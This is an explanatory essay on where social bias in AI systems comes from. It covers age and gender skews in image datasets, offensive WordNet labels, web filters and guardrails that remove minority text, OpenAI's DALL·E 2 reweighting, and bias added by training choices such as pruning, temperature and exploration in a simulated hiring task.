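### Young women and older men

Age is the clearest example of a skew that can arise without hateful content. In their June 2026 audit, *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar sampled about a million links from the dataset. Fewer than half still led to the original image. In those images, they found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse, and used two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, to estimate each person's age, gender and race.

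People aged 20 to 39 dominated in both programs' estimates. Young women and older men were more common than they would be if age and gender were unrelated, so middle-aged and older women were scarce. Women were overrepresented below age 30 and men above it in FairFace's estimates, while the dividing line was 40 in DeepFace's.

The finding about young adults is weaker than it sounds, because the audit measures skew against an even balance between groups. People in their twenties outnumber people over 70 in most countries, so even a perfectly representative sample would look skewed. The difference between women and men doesn't have this problem, because women live longer on average and a representative collection of photographs would not show them as younger.

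The programs could have created the difference by underestimating women's ages. FairFace puts a face in the correct age group only about 60% of the time, and the two programs may make the same errors. To check for this, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, included dated photographs of celebrities, whose ages could be calculated from public dates of birth instead of estimated. Female celebrities were still 6.5 years younger than male ones on the film site IMDb, 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia and 5.4 years younger in Google Images.

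Celebrities are a special case, since film studios may prefer younger women. But Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern across nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, including pictures of ordinary occupations. They then compared Google's pictures of 867 occupations with US census data, in which working women and men do not differ systematically in age. In sales, production and service work, women were older than men in every year of the census data, but Google's pictures showed the men as older.

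The census comparison covers only five broad industries, because no age and gender figures exist for single occupations. A difference within an industry could partly reflect which jobs the researchers could match. The age gap was wider for jobs with higher status or pay, but these correlations were very weak (about 0.1).

Text contains the same association. In GPT-2, social categories closer to references to men were also closer to references to older people (r = 0.87). Eight other language models showed a similar pattern.

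Image data can skew how a model portrays older women without insulting them. Suppose a website illustrates its articles about managers with 50-year-old men and 30-year-old women. Even if every picture were flattering and every caption polite, a model trained on the site would still learn to associate women in charge with youth. The distortion is ageist because it presents youth as normal for women but not for men, and makes older women in senior jobs look like exceptions.

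People share the assumption, and pictures can strengthen it. In an experiment with 459 Americans, some participants searched Google for pictures of occupations, while the others searched for unrelated things such as apples. Those who searched for unrelated things still guessed that workers were about two years younger in occupations they considered female. Searching for pictures of occupations widened the gap by 0.8 years. Editors and photographers who hold the same assumption may then choose pictures that confirm it.

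### The same age gap in ChatGPT's résumés

In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. Most of the requests named the applicant, using 16 female and 16 male names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Within the same occupation, ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 years less relevant experience.

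The researchers then asked ChatGPT to score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and scores rose more with age for men than for women, so older men scored highest. The difference between men's and women's gains was small, about 0.04 points per year of age, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. An employer who ranked many close candidates by score might still favour older men, but the experiment did not test real applications.

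The résumé gap runs in the same direction as the gap in online pictures and text, but the experiment does not show that they caused it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o mini's training data, so researchers can't count the ages of women and men in it as they can with LAION. Post-training may also have changed the model's behavior. Guilbeault and colleagues leave the causes for future research, but they suggest one possible cause, that men write most of the text on Reddit and Wikipedia. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues warn more generally that imbalances in a dataset do not translate simply into bias in a model.

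Removing hostile content would do little to narrow this age gap, whatever its exact cause. Narrowing it would require adding pictures and descriptions of older women, or giving more weight to those already in the data. According to Stanford University (2025), the researchers criticised AI companies for relying too much on simplistic filtering.

### Labels from a dictionary

Some offensive associations in image data came from dictionary words used as labels, rather than from what people posted on the web. ImageNet's creators took its categories from the nouns in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They then searched the web for matching pictures and paid people to check the results. A dictionary has good reason to include slurs and judgements, since people use them. But when ImageNet used these words as categories, a word such as "loser" became a type of person that a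 program could learn to recognise in pictures.

*Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) examines ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people and concludes that at most 158 should remain. The others were either offensive or described things that a photograph can't show. An annotator deciding whether a picture shows a thief, for example, can only go by clothing, expression or skin colour. The label then records the annotator's prejudice as a fact about the picture, even if the picture came from a harmless web page.

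Tiny Images, a collection of nearly 80 million very small pictures, had racist and sexist slurs among its labels. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built it by searching the web for nouns from WordNet, which included the slurs. The researchers withdrew the collection in 2020 after Birhane and Prabhu drew attention to the labels.

This source of bias probably had a limited effect on the best-known image classifiers. The most common version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, and only three are types of people: bridegroom, ballplayer and scuba diver. A model trained on it never learned the offensive categories, although it could still pick up associations from people who happened to be in pictures of dogs or furniture.

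CLIP-type models learn from captions rather than a fixed list of categories, so whoever uses the model supplies the labels. "Criminal" was an option in Birhane's test because the auditors had included it, following OpenAI's example. The test shows how the models rank a set of insulting labels, and adding a neutral one such as "a person in a grey T-shirt" might have changed the result completely. A security company that used such a model to find "a suspicious person" would force the same kind of judgement, since a photograph can't show whether someone deserves suspicion.

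## What is missing from the data, and what filters take out

A dataset can also bias a model through what it lacks. A model trained on few examples of a group may work less well for people in that group. If the data contains plenty of text about the group but little by its members, the model learns mainly how outsiders describe them. Developers' filters can cause or worsen either problem.

### Unequal accuracy

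*Gender Shades*, published in 2018 by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the classic study of unequal accuracy. They tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a face as male or female. Common test sets contained few dark-skinned women, so they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but 21% to 35% of the darker-skinned women.

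The companies had not published their training data, so the study could not show that a shortage of dark-skinned women in the data caused the errors, but later results make this likely. Microsoft expanded its training data, and when Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, *Actionable Auditing*, its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21% to 1.5%. The rate had fallen from 35% to 4% for Face++ and from 35% to 17% for IBM. Microsoft had also improved the classifier itself, so the new data may not account for all of the improvement. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of these women. The original figures are now mainly of historical interest, because IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020 and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the gender feature.

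### Descriptions by outsiders

Showing that a model has learned a one-sided picture is harder, because web pages rarely record who wrote them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives a suggestive example from C4. The researchers tested a question-answering model built on one trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that each required a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model's answers were among the most favourable for Jewish people and among the least favourable for Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of emotionally charged words in paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab".

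That gap of 7.5 percentage points was only 4.5 points in the corpus's *New York Times* articles, and it disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera, a news network based in Qatar. More text from Arab publishers might therefore make a model's answers about Arabs less negative. But Dodge and colleagues did not train a model with more of this text, and they say they have not shown a causal link between the word counts and the model's answers.

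*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. A dialect classifier found it in 0.07% of C4's documents. The share was highest in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus (0.18%), and lowest in the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu (0.0009%). Many Black Americans write in mainstream English online, and the classifier can't count them, so these figures don't measure how many Black authors are missing.

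Much of the dialect text in C4 gives a distorted picture of its speakers. About 12% of the documents shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. Three native speakers read a sample and judged that 51% of the texts with the dialect's features probably did not come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media to sell things. The readers also rated about a quarter of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but their ratings agreed no more than expected by chance, so that figure is unreliable.

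### How filters select pages

Developers discard most of what a crawler collects. C4's developers started with 1.1 billion English pages from April 2019 and kept 365 million. They and others have used several kinds of filter, and each can remove minority speech in its own way:

- A blocklist rejects every page that contains a banned word, regardless of who uses it or why.
- A toxicity classifier can mistake a dialect or the name of a minority for hostility.
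- A quality classifier keeps pages that resemble a reference collection such as Wikipedia, which favours people who write about similar subjects in a similar style.
- A language detector, meant to keep only English, can reject English that contains foreign names or switches between languages.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used website owners' self-descriptions to find out whose pages ten quality and language filters remove. One quality classifier had learned to prefer pages that Reddit users link to. Keeping only the 10% of pages it scored highest would retain 43% of game developers' pages, while dropping the 10% it scored lowest would remove 31% of home inspectors' pages. A classifier based on Wikipedia would drop 20% of the pages by people who call themselves "momma", twice the average rate. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with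 Eastern Asia as those associated with Northern Europe.

However, the filters did not consistently favour the powerful. They kept pages by individuals more often than pages by organisations, and a country's scores were not significantly related to the size of its economy. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored lower on quality, but the effect was small. Lucy and colleagues also cite Gururangan and colleagues' study of American high-school newspapers, in which GPT-3's quality filter favoured text from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

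### The C4 blocklist

C4's developers filtered the corpus with a list of banned words originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without this filter. The filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in English typical of Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English typical of white Americans.

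Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the documents removed by the blocklist into 50 clusters by subject. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual, while others covered medicine, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear in removed pages. They read a sample of removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed many harmless ones, including discussions of same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web data.

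The 42% figure is uncertain because the dialect classifier makes many mistakes on web pages. Deas and colleagues, who used the same classifier, had people check its results on C4. Readers found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts to which the classifier assigned a 50% to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23% of those to which it assigned at least 90%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so some of the removed "African American English" was probably spam.

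The blocklist also can't explain most of the shortage, because the dialect was already rare before the list was applied. By Deas and colleagues' count, it made up 0.11% of documents before and 0.07% afterwards. The rest of the shortage must come from who writes online, how they write there, what the crawler collects and what earlier filters discard.

### Seven filters on newer pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested C4's blocklist and six other filters on Common Crawl pages from August 2024. They drew five samples of about 103,000 documents, which had an average of 128,000 mentions of people with Wikipedia pages per sample. They sorted these people by sex and by whether they were of Western or "post-colonial" origin, a category that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

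| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, another toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
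| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

All five filters aimed at harmful content affected a group of women most, partly because of what the women are famous for. Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. Some removals were mistakes, such as those triggered by the phrase "married to", one of the most frequent matches for the slur list.

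The effect on the balance between the sexes was small, though. Men already outnumbered women almost four to one before filtering, and the blocklist reduced women's share of mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2% (the second figure is calculated from the table). The blocklist would probably remove more in practice, because C4's developers discarded a whole page for one banned word, while this test removed single sentences.

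The quality classifiers had the opposite effect. The one based on OpenWebText would raise women's share of mentions to 24.7%. But it increased the harmful share of the text by about a quarter, because it kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences.

### A second round of removal

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) extended this work to guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while an assistant is in use. The study tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails: Meta's Llama-Guard, the academic model MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The table shows how often five of these systems flagged sentences about different groups of people. Cisgender means not transgender.

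| System | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Llama-Guard | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These rates are so high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, which can distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the filters together flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about women and 100 of 1,000 about men, and the blocklist flags 8 of those 10 and 50 of those 100. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate would be 80% for women and 50% for men, even though it flagged six times as many sentences about men. Dolma's classifier may show this distortion. It treated women and men almost equally in the 2026 audit,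 but in the 2025 benchmark, which counted all mentions, it removed mentions of Western women three times as often as mentions of Western men.

The audit supports a narrower conclusion about the guardrails. Among sentences that some filter already treats as suspicious, the guardrails are more likely to flag those about women or transgender people. Sexual vocabulary may explain much of this, since MD-Judge's and Qwen3Guard's decisions agreed moderately with the blocklist's, and the blocklist consists mostly of sexual words.

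The most extreme result was for sentences that mentioned Central Americans, of which the blocklist flagged 99.3% and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9%. These rates may be so high because many of the sentences came from a few similar pages, such as sexual advertisements, rather than because the names of Central American countries trigger the filters.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence describing how doctors examine a wart. But Stranisci and colleagues had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, and such sentences are harder to judge than most. The percentages therefore overstate how often the systems are wrong in general.

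### Sexual images and DALL·E 2

The best evidence that a filter can change a model's bias comes from OpenAI's controlled comparison of two image generators. Before training its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, the company built classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures from the training data. To test them, it trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that when asked for "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data drew more men than women, and the copy trained on the filtered data drew almost only men.

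OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that the filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures broke none of OpenAI's rules.

To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained a small classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each, and set the weight to

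$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts as four copies. Pictures that resemble the removed ones stand in for them this way. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak, because a perfect one would learn exactly which pictures the filter removes and give all the others the same weight, which would correct nothing.

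The weights brought the frequencies of both words within about 1% of their original values. After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias. This is good evidence that the filter caused the extra bias, although OpenAI gives no counts for the "ceo" pictures. "Woman" became only about 9% less common relative to "man" in the captions, which seems too little to explain by itself why women nearly disappeared. The filter may have removed far more women from some settings than from others, or the model may have exaggerated a small shift.

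Reweighting also leaves the bias of the original data in place, since OpenAI aimed only to undo what the filter had added. For the next version, OpenAI made the filter less strict. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training data and reduced the bias against generating women. In a study by Hong and colleagues, cited by Lucy and colleagues, filtering images with CLIP excluded data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates.

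### When removing hostility removes voices

Bender and colleagues warn that filtering out harmful content can also remove text written by the people that content targets. A filter that is good at removing hostile text can therefore still fail to keep the group's own text.

Suppose the web has 40 hostile pages about a minority, 100 pages by its members and 1,000 neutral pages about it by outsiders. A blocklist removes half of the hostile pages, 42% of the members' pages and 6% of the neutral ones. That leaves 20, 58 and 940.

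| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages per 100 pages by members | 40 | 34 |
| Pages by members per 100 neutral pages by outsiders | 10 | 6 |

There is now less hostile text relative to the group's own writing, but outsiders also account for a larger share of the descriptions of the group. Whether a model trained on the remaining pages would be more or less biased depends on which ratio matters more. If the blocklist caught less than 42% of the hostile pages, both ratios would get worse. To find out which case applies, an audit would have to measure how much hostile text about a group a filter catches and how much of the group's own text it removes. Neither the C4 study nor the two audits by Stranisci and his co-authors measured both.

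### Better classifiers and added data

Supporters of filtering can reply that these faults come from crude filters, and that better classifiers and more text from the affected groups would avoid the trade-off. The 2025 benchmark gives this reply some support, since Perspective removed references to women and men at nearly the same rate. But Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, while Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649, so the two rates may have been close mainly because Perspective removed so little.

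The 2026 audit is less encouraging. The three guardrails are language models with about 8 billion parameters, which can take context into account, unlike a word list, but they still flagged suspicious sentences about women and transgender people more often. The four pretraining filters missed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge put in its category for toxic and unfairly representative content. Larger models may well do better, but outsiders often can't check what developers use. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that many recent ones describe their filters vaguely or not at all.

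Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, some based on large language models, and 13 gave lower scores to pages in African American Language than to pages in mainstream English. This result has the same weakness as the C4 figures, because the same dialect classifier selected the pages, at a setting where most of the C4 pages it labeled African American Language were mislabeled. Some of the filters may have been correctly rejecting lists of search terms.

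Even a filter that removes every sexual picture and nothing else will remove more pictures of women than of men if women appear in more of the sexual pictures. Developers would then have to correct the imbalance by reweighting the remaining pictures or adding pictures of women in other settings.

Adding text is also difficult, because little of the kind that most filters favor exists online. When Deas and colleagues compared sources of African American Language, 11 of the 16 filters favored transcripts of natural conversation over tweets and song lyrics. The transcripts in their test come to at most about 700,000 words, while C4 has 156 billion tokens. Collecting more would require recording people's conversations, and Deas and colleagues warn that doing this without the community's consent could endanger privacy or spread new caricatures. They also cite a study in which African American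 users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so such users may want a model that understands their dialect without imitating it.

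## What the learning procedure adds, and biases that form without prejudiced data

Two developers can train on the same data and still produce models that treat people differently. In June 2020, researchers argued publicly about how much this matters after a Twitter user gave a pixelated photo of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that turns low-resolution faces into detailed ones, and got back a sharp picture of a white man. VentureBeat reported that PULSE also gave the actor Samuel L. Jackson blond hair, turned Muhammad Ali into a white man and gave Asian women white features.

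### Was PULSE's bias in the data?

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the main posts from the argument. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that PULSE relied on a network trained mainly on pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then at Google, replied that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased datasets. Yoav Goldberg, who criticised her *Stochastic Parrots* paper the following year, also disagreed with LeCun. He wrote that some systems are biased regardless of their data and that others amplify a small bias.

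LeCun answered that he had meant this particular system, and listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and how people deploy it. He still considered data the main cause in modern systems. Older programs used features that engineers designed by hand, such as measurements of a face, while modern networks learn their own features from raw pixels.

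PULSE is a useful case because it has two separate parts, a face generator called StyleGAN and a method for searching the faces it can produce. PULSE looks for a face that, when shrunk, matches the blurred photo, rather than sharpening the photo itself. Many different faces shrink to the same few pixels, so the photo can't determine the answer. StyleGAN's training pictures affect which faces are easy to find, and the search method affects which of them PULSE returns.

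The artist Mario Klingemann kept StyleGAN and changed only the search, starting it from different random points. He got more non-white faces from the same photo of Obama, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. PULSE's developers blamed racially imbalanced training data. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that a version they trained on more varied faces was between 79% and 90% accurate on race. Klingemann's demonstration covers only one photo, but it shows that the data was not the only cause of the bias in that case.

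Another participant, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, pointed to the way training measures errors. He wrote that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared errors, while more people might look Black if it minimised absolute errors. When a model must make one guess for everybody, minimising squared errors gives the mean and minimising absolute errors gives the median. Suppose skin tone runs from 0 (darkest) to 1 (lightest), with 70% of people at 0.8 and 30% at 0.3. The mean is 0.65 and the median is 0.8. In this example, minimising absolute errors makes everyone look like the lighter-skinned majority, the opposite of what he predicted. But he was right that the choice of error measure changes the output when the data stay the same.

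### Training time, privacy and compression

Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* that the learning procedure also contributes to bias. Training usually rewards a model for being accurate on average. A group that makes up 1% of the examples has little effect on that average, so a model with limited capacity does better by concentrating on common cases. Hooker compares this to building a house with a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room means smaller bedrooms.

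The length of training matters because networks tend to learn common patterns first and rare or difficult ones later. Stopping early therefore reduces accuracy mainly on unusual examples. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports training for 20 to 100 passes through a set of celebrity photographs because relatively long training gave both higher accuracy and less bias.

Privacy protection can have a similar effect. Developers using differential privacy limit how much any one example can change the model and add random noise to each adjustment, to prevent anyone from working out whether a particular person's data was included. The noise can easily drown out what the model would have learned from a group with few examples. Hooker cites work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which these techniques reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African American English.

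The best measurements concern compression, which makes a model small enough for a phone. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They then compressed the networks by pruning, which removes the parameters closest to zero. They trained 30 networks for each level of pruning, because networks trained on the same data vary with their random starting values. Removing 95% of the parameters reduced accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%.

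The errors were unevenly distributed. The table gives error rates before and after this pruning, with the latter calculated from the relative changes in the paper.

| Group | Other hair called blond | Blond hair missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.7% → 67.9% | 2.4% → 3.0% |
| Women | 4.12% → 4.38% | 19.1% → 26.8% | 7.2% → 8.9% |
| People labelled young | 2.59% → 2.68% | 21.4% → 28.6% | 5.2% → 6.2% |
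| People not labelled young | 3.18% → 4.33% | 24.5% → 33.1% | 5.7% → 7.8% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that the rate at which the network wrongly labelled hair as blond rose by 49.5% for men and only 6.3% for women. They connect this to the rarity of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training pictures, compared with 14% for blond women. But the comparison depends on the type of error. The rate of missed blond hair rose more for women, and the total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

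The result for age is more consistent. The total error rate rose by 36% for people not labelled young and by 21% for those who were. The pruned networks kept more of their accuracy on young faces, which make up most of the collection. This disparity did not require any caption or label to express contempt for older people.

Before any pruning, the networks in the experiment already missed 63% of blond men and 19% of blond women, a far larger gap than pruning created. Pruning made some existing differences worse, but a shortage of examples of blond men is the more likely explanation for the original gap.

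Hooker's case for paying attention to design is partly practical. LeCun had recommended equalising how often a network sees each category during training. To do that, developers need to know which groups are at risk and have labels for them, which most large datasets lack. Choosing a gentler form of compression doesn't require labels. Hooker also worries that engineers who regard bias as a data problem will leave it for someone else to solve.

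### How a majority becomes a certainty

The networks in the hair experiment made more mistakes about some people. A model can also exaggerate an association in its training data, which is called bias amplification. This can happen even if the model has learned the data perfectly.

Suppose women make up 66% of the people in pictures of cooking, and a program must name the sex of a cook who is too blurred to make out. If it always answers "woman", it will be right 66% of the time. If it answers "woman" at random in 66% of cases and "man" in the rest, it will be right in only

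$$0.66^2 + 0.34^2 = 0.55$$

or 55% of cases. A developer who selects for accuracy will therefore prefer the program that always answers "woman", and a 66% majority in the data becomes 100% of the outputs.

The model may have learned the correct proportion all the same. A language model that minimises its errors in predicting the next word should give "she" a probability of 66% here. The exaggeration comes when a program picks the likeliest word every time instead of drawing words in proportion to their probabilities. Developers can choose anything in between with a setting called temperature. At temperature $T$, a word with probability $p$ competing against a single alternative appears with probability

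$$q = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

With the same data and parameters, the model writes "she" 66% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 79% of the time at 0.5. The share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), by Zhao and colleagues, made amplification a research topic. It examined programs that predict several related things about a picture, including the activity shown and the gender of the person doing it, and found that they exaggerated the gender imbalance in their training set. Zhao and colleagues reduced the exaggeration by constraining the predictions as a whole, so that a program could no longer choose the more likely gender in every picture regardless of the total.

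Later work traced some bias to the learning procedure itself. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) showed that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters, gives too much weight to weak clues when training data are scarce. For example, glasses, a beard and a tie might each be slightly more common among the engineers in a small photo collection. If the model overrates each of these clues and most of them favor "engineer", it will give that answer too often. Removing selected weak clues reduced the bias without lowering accuracy, and sometimes raised accuracy modestly, so this part of the bias was not making the model more accurate.

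*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) used a simple image-classification task with controlled bias in the data. Amplification was related to the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence and to the amount of training data, and it varied greatly during training. It occurred mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the class the model was supposed to predict. For example, a hospital photograph might clearly show a woman but not whether she is a doctor or a nurse. A model that has seen more female nurses than female doctors can improve its guess by using her sex, but it will then label too many women as nurses.

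*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) proposes a mathematical explanation for such results. It models how design choices, such as the number of parameters and the penalty on large parameter values, interact with properties of the data, such as imbalance between groups and errors in the labels. If amplification depends on these interactions, nobody can assign a fixed share of it to the algorithm and the rest to the data.

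### When the comparison creates the amplification

Measuring how much an image generator amplifies bias requires comparing its prompts with similarly worded training captions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Stable Diffusion appeared to considerably exaggerate gender differences between jobs, but that most of the effect came from differences in wording between the prompts and the captions.

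They covered 62 occupations and used four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", generating 500 pictures for each combination. For comparison, they took 500 training pictures per occupation whose captions mentioned it. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women made up 25% of engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones. Those shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split, so the amplification was 15 points. The average amplification over all jobs and prompts was 12.57 points.

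However, nearly 60% of the training captions specified the person's gender, while the prompts never did. People mention gender in captions more often when it is unexpected, which is also why "male nurse" can be a more common phrase than "female nurse". Among pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women specified gender, compared with 30% of those for men. In male-dominated jobs, women therefore make up a larger share of the pictures whose captions specify gender than of those whose captions don't. Among engineers whose captions didn't specify gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in Stable Diffusion's images of engineers.

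Wording also changes what the name of an occupation refers to. Training captions with "president" included the heads of business associations and a basketball team's president of operations, while the prompts mostly produced images of national leaders. To reduce such differences, Seshadri and colleagues selected the captions most similar to each prompt.

| Comparison | Apparent amplification (percentage points) |
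|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't specify gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't specify gender | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is small partly because that test is easy. Most of the reused captions specified a gender, and Stable Diffusion drew that gender more than 98% of the time. With captions that did not specify gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is still small but statistically clear. For the "portrait photo" prompt, it was 8.7 points even with closely matched captions. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to interpret prompts, and CLIP's training data are not public, so the study can't separate CLIP's contribution.

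These results mostly rule out the learning procedure as a source of bias, at least for this model and this type of bias. But users who ask for an engineer don't usually specify a gender, and only 10% of the pictures they get show women, even though women make up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures. The model has correctly learned that when a caption doesn't mention an engineer's gender, the engineer is nearly always a man. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts, which might narrow the gap. The same mismatch between captions and prompts could account for some of the gender bias in CLIP that Girrbach's caption counts left unexplained.

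### Copying behaviour without sharing the preference

In all these cases, the data contained an imbalance between groups, even if it was only a shortage of pictures. A model can also acquire a bias from text that describes the bias as a mistake. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) ran four studies of economic biases with ChatGPT-4o and Qwen, a Chinese model. Both models showed social proof, the tendency to prefer what other people have chosen. They did so even when the behaviour described in the prompt clearly revealed nothing about people's preferences.

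Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that scientific papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. If this also happens with social bias, a psychology article on how employers underrate older applicants could teach a model to underrate them too. Their experiments didn't test social bias, and preferring a popular product is quite different from prejudice against a group. But such an effect would be hard to filter out, because even the most careful research on discrimination could teach models the bias it describes.

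### Hiring from four invented groups

A stronger test is whether models develop a bias about people who don't appear in the training data. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models act as hiring consultants in a fictional town whose residents came from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model saw one vacancy and chose between four applicants, one from each village, knowing nothing else about them. It then learned whether the person had been a good fit, and earned a point if so. The model wasn't told that every applicant had a 90% chance of success at every job.

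The 20 jobs fell into four classes, according to whether people see them as requiring competence, warmth, both or neither. Lawyers, for example, counted as competent but not warm, and childcare aides as warm but not competent. Wu and colleagues measured segregation with a stratification index. For each group $g$, they calculated the entropy of its jobs, which measures how widely they are spread over the four classes:

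$$H_g = -\sum_{j=1}^{4} p_{g,j} \log_2 p_{g,j}$$

Here $p_{g,j}$ is the share of the group's jobs that fall in class $j$. Entropy is 2 if the jobs are spread evenly and 0 if they are all in one class. The index for a run is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups, so 0 means no segregation and 2 means every group is confined to a single class. If each group had 85% of its jobs in one class and 15% in another, the index would be about 1.4.

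| Who made the choices | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

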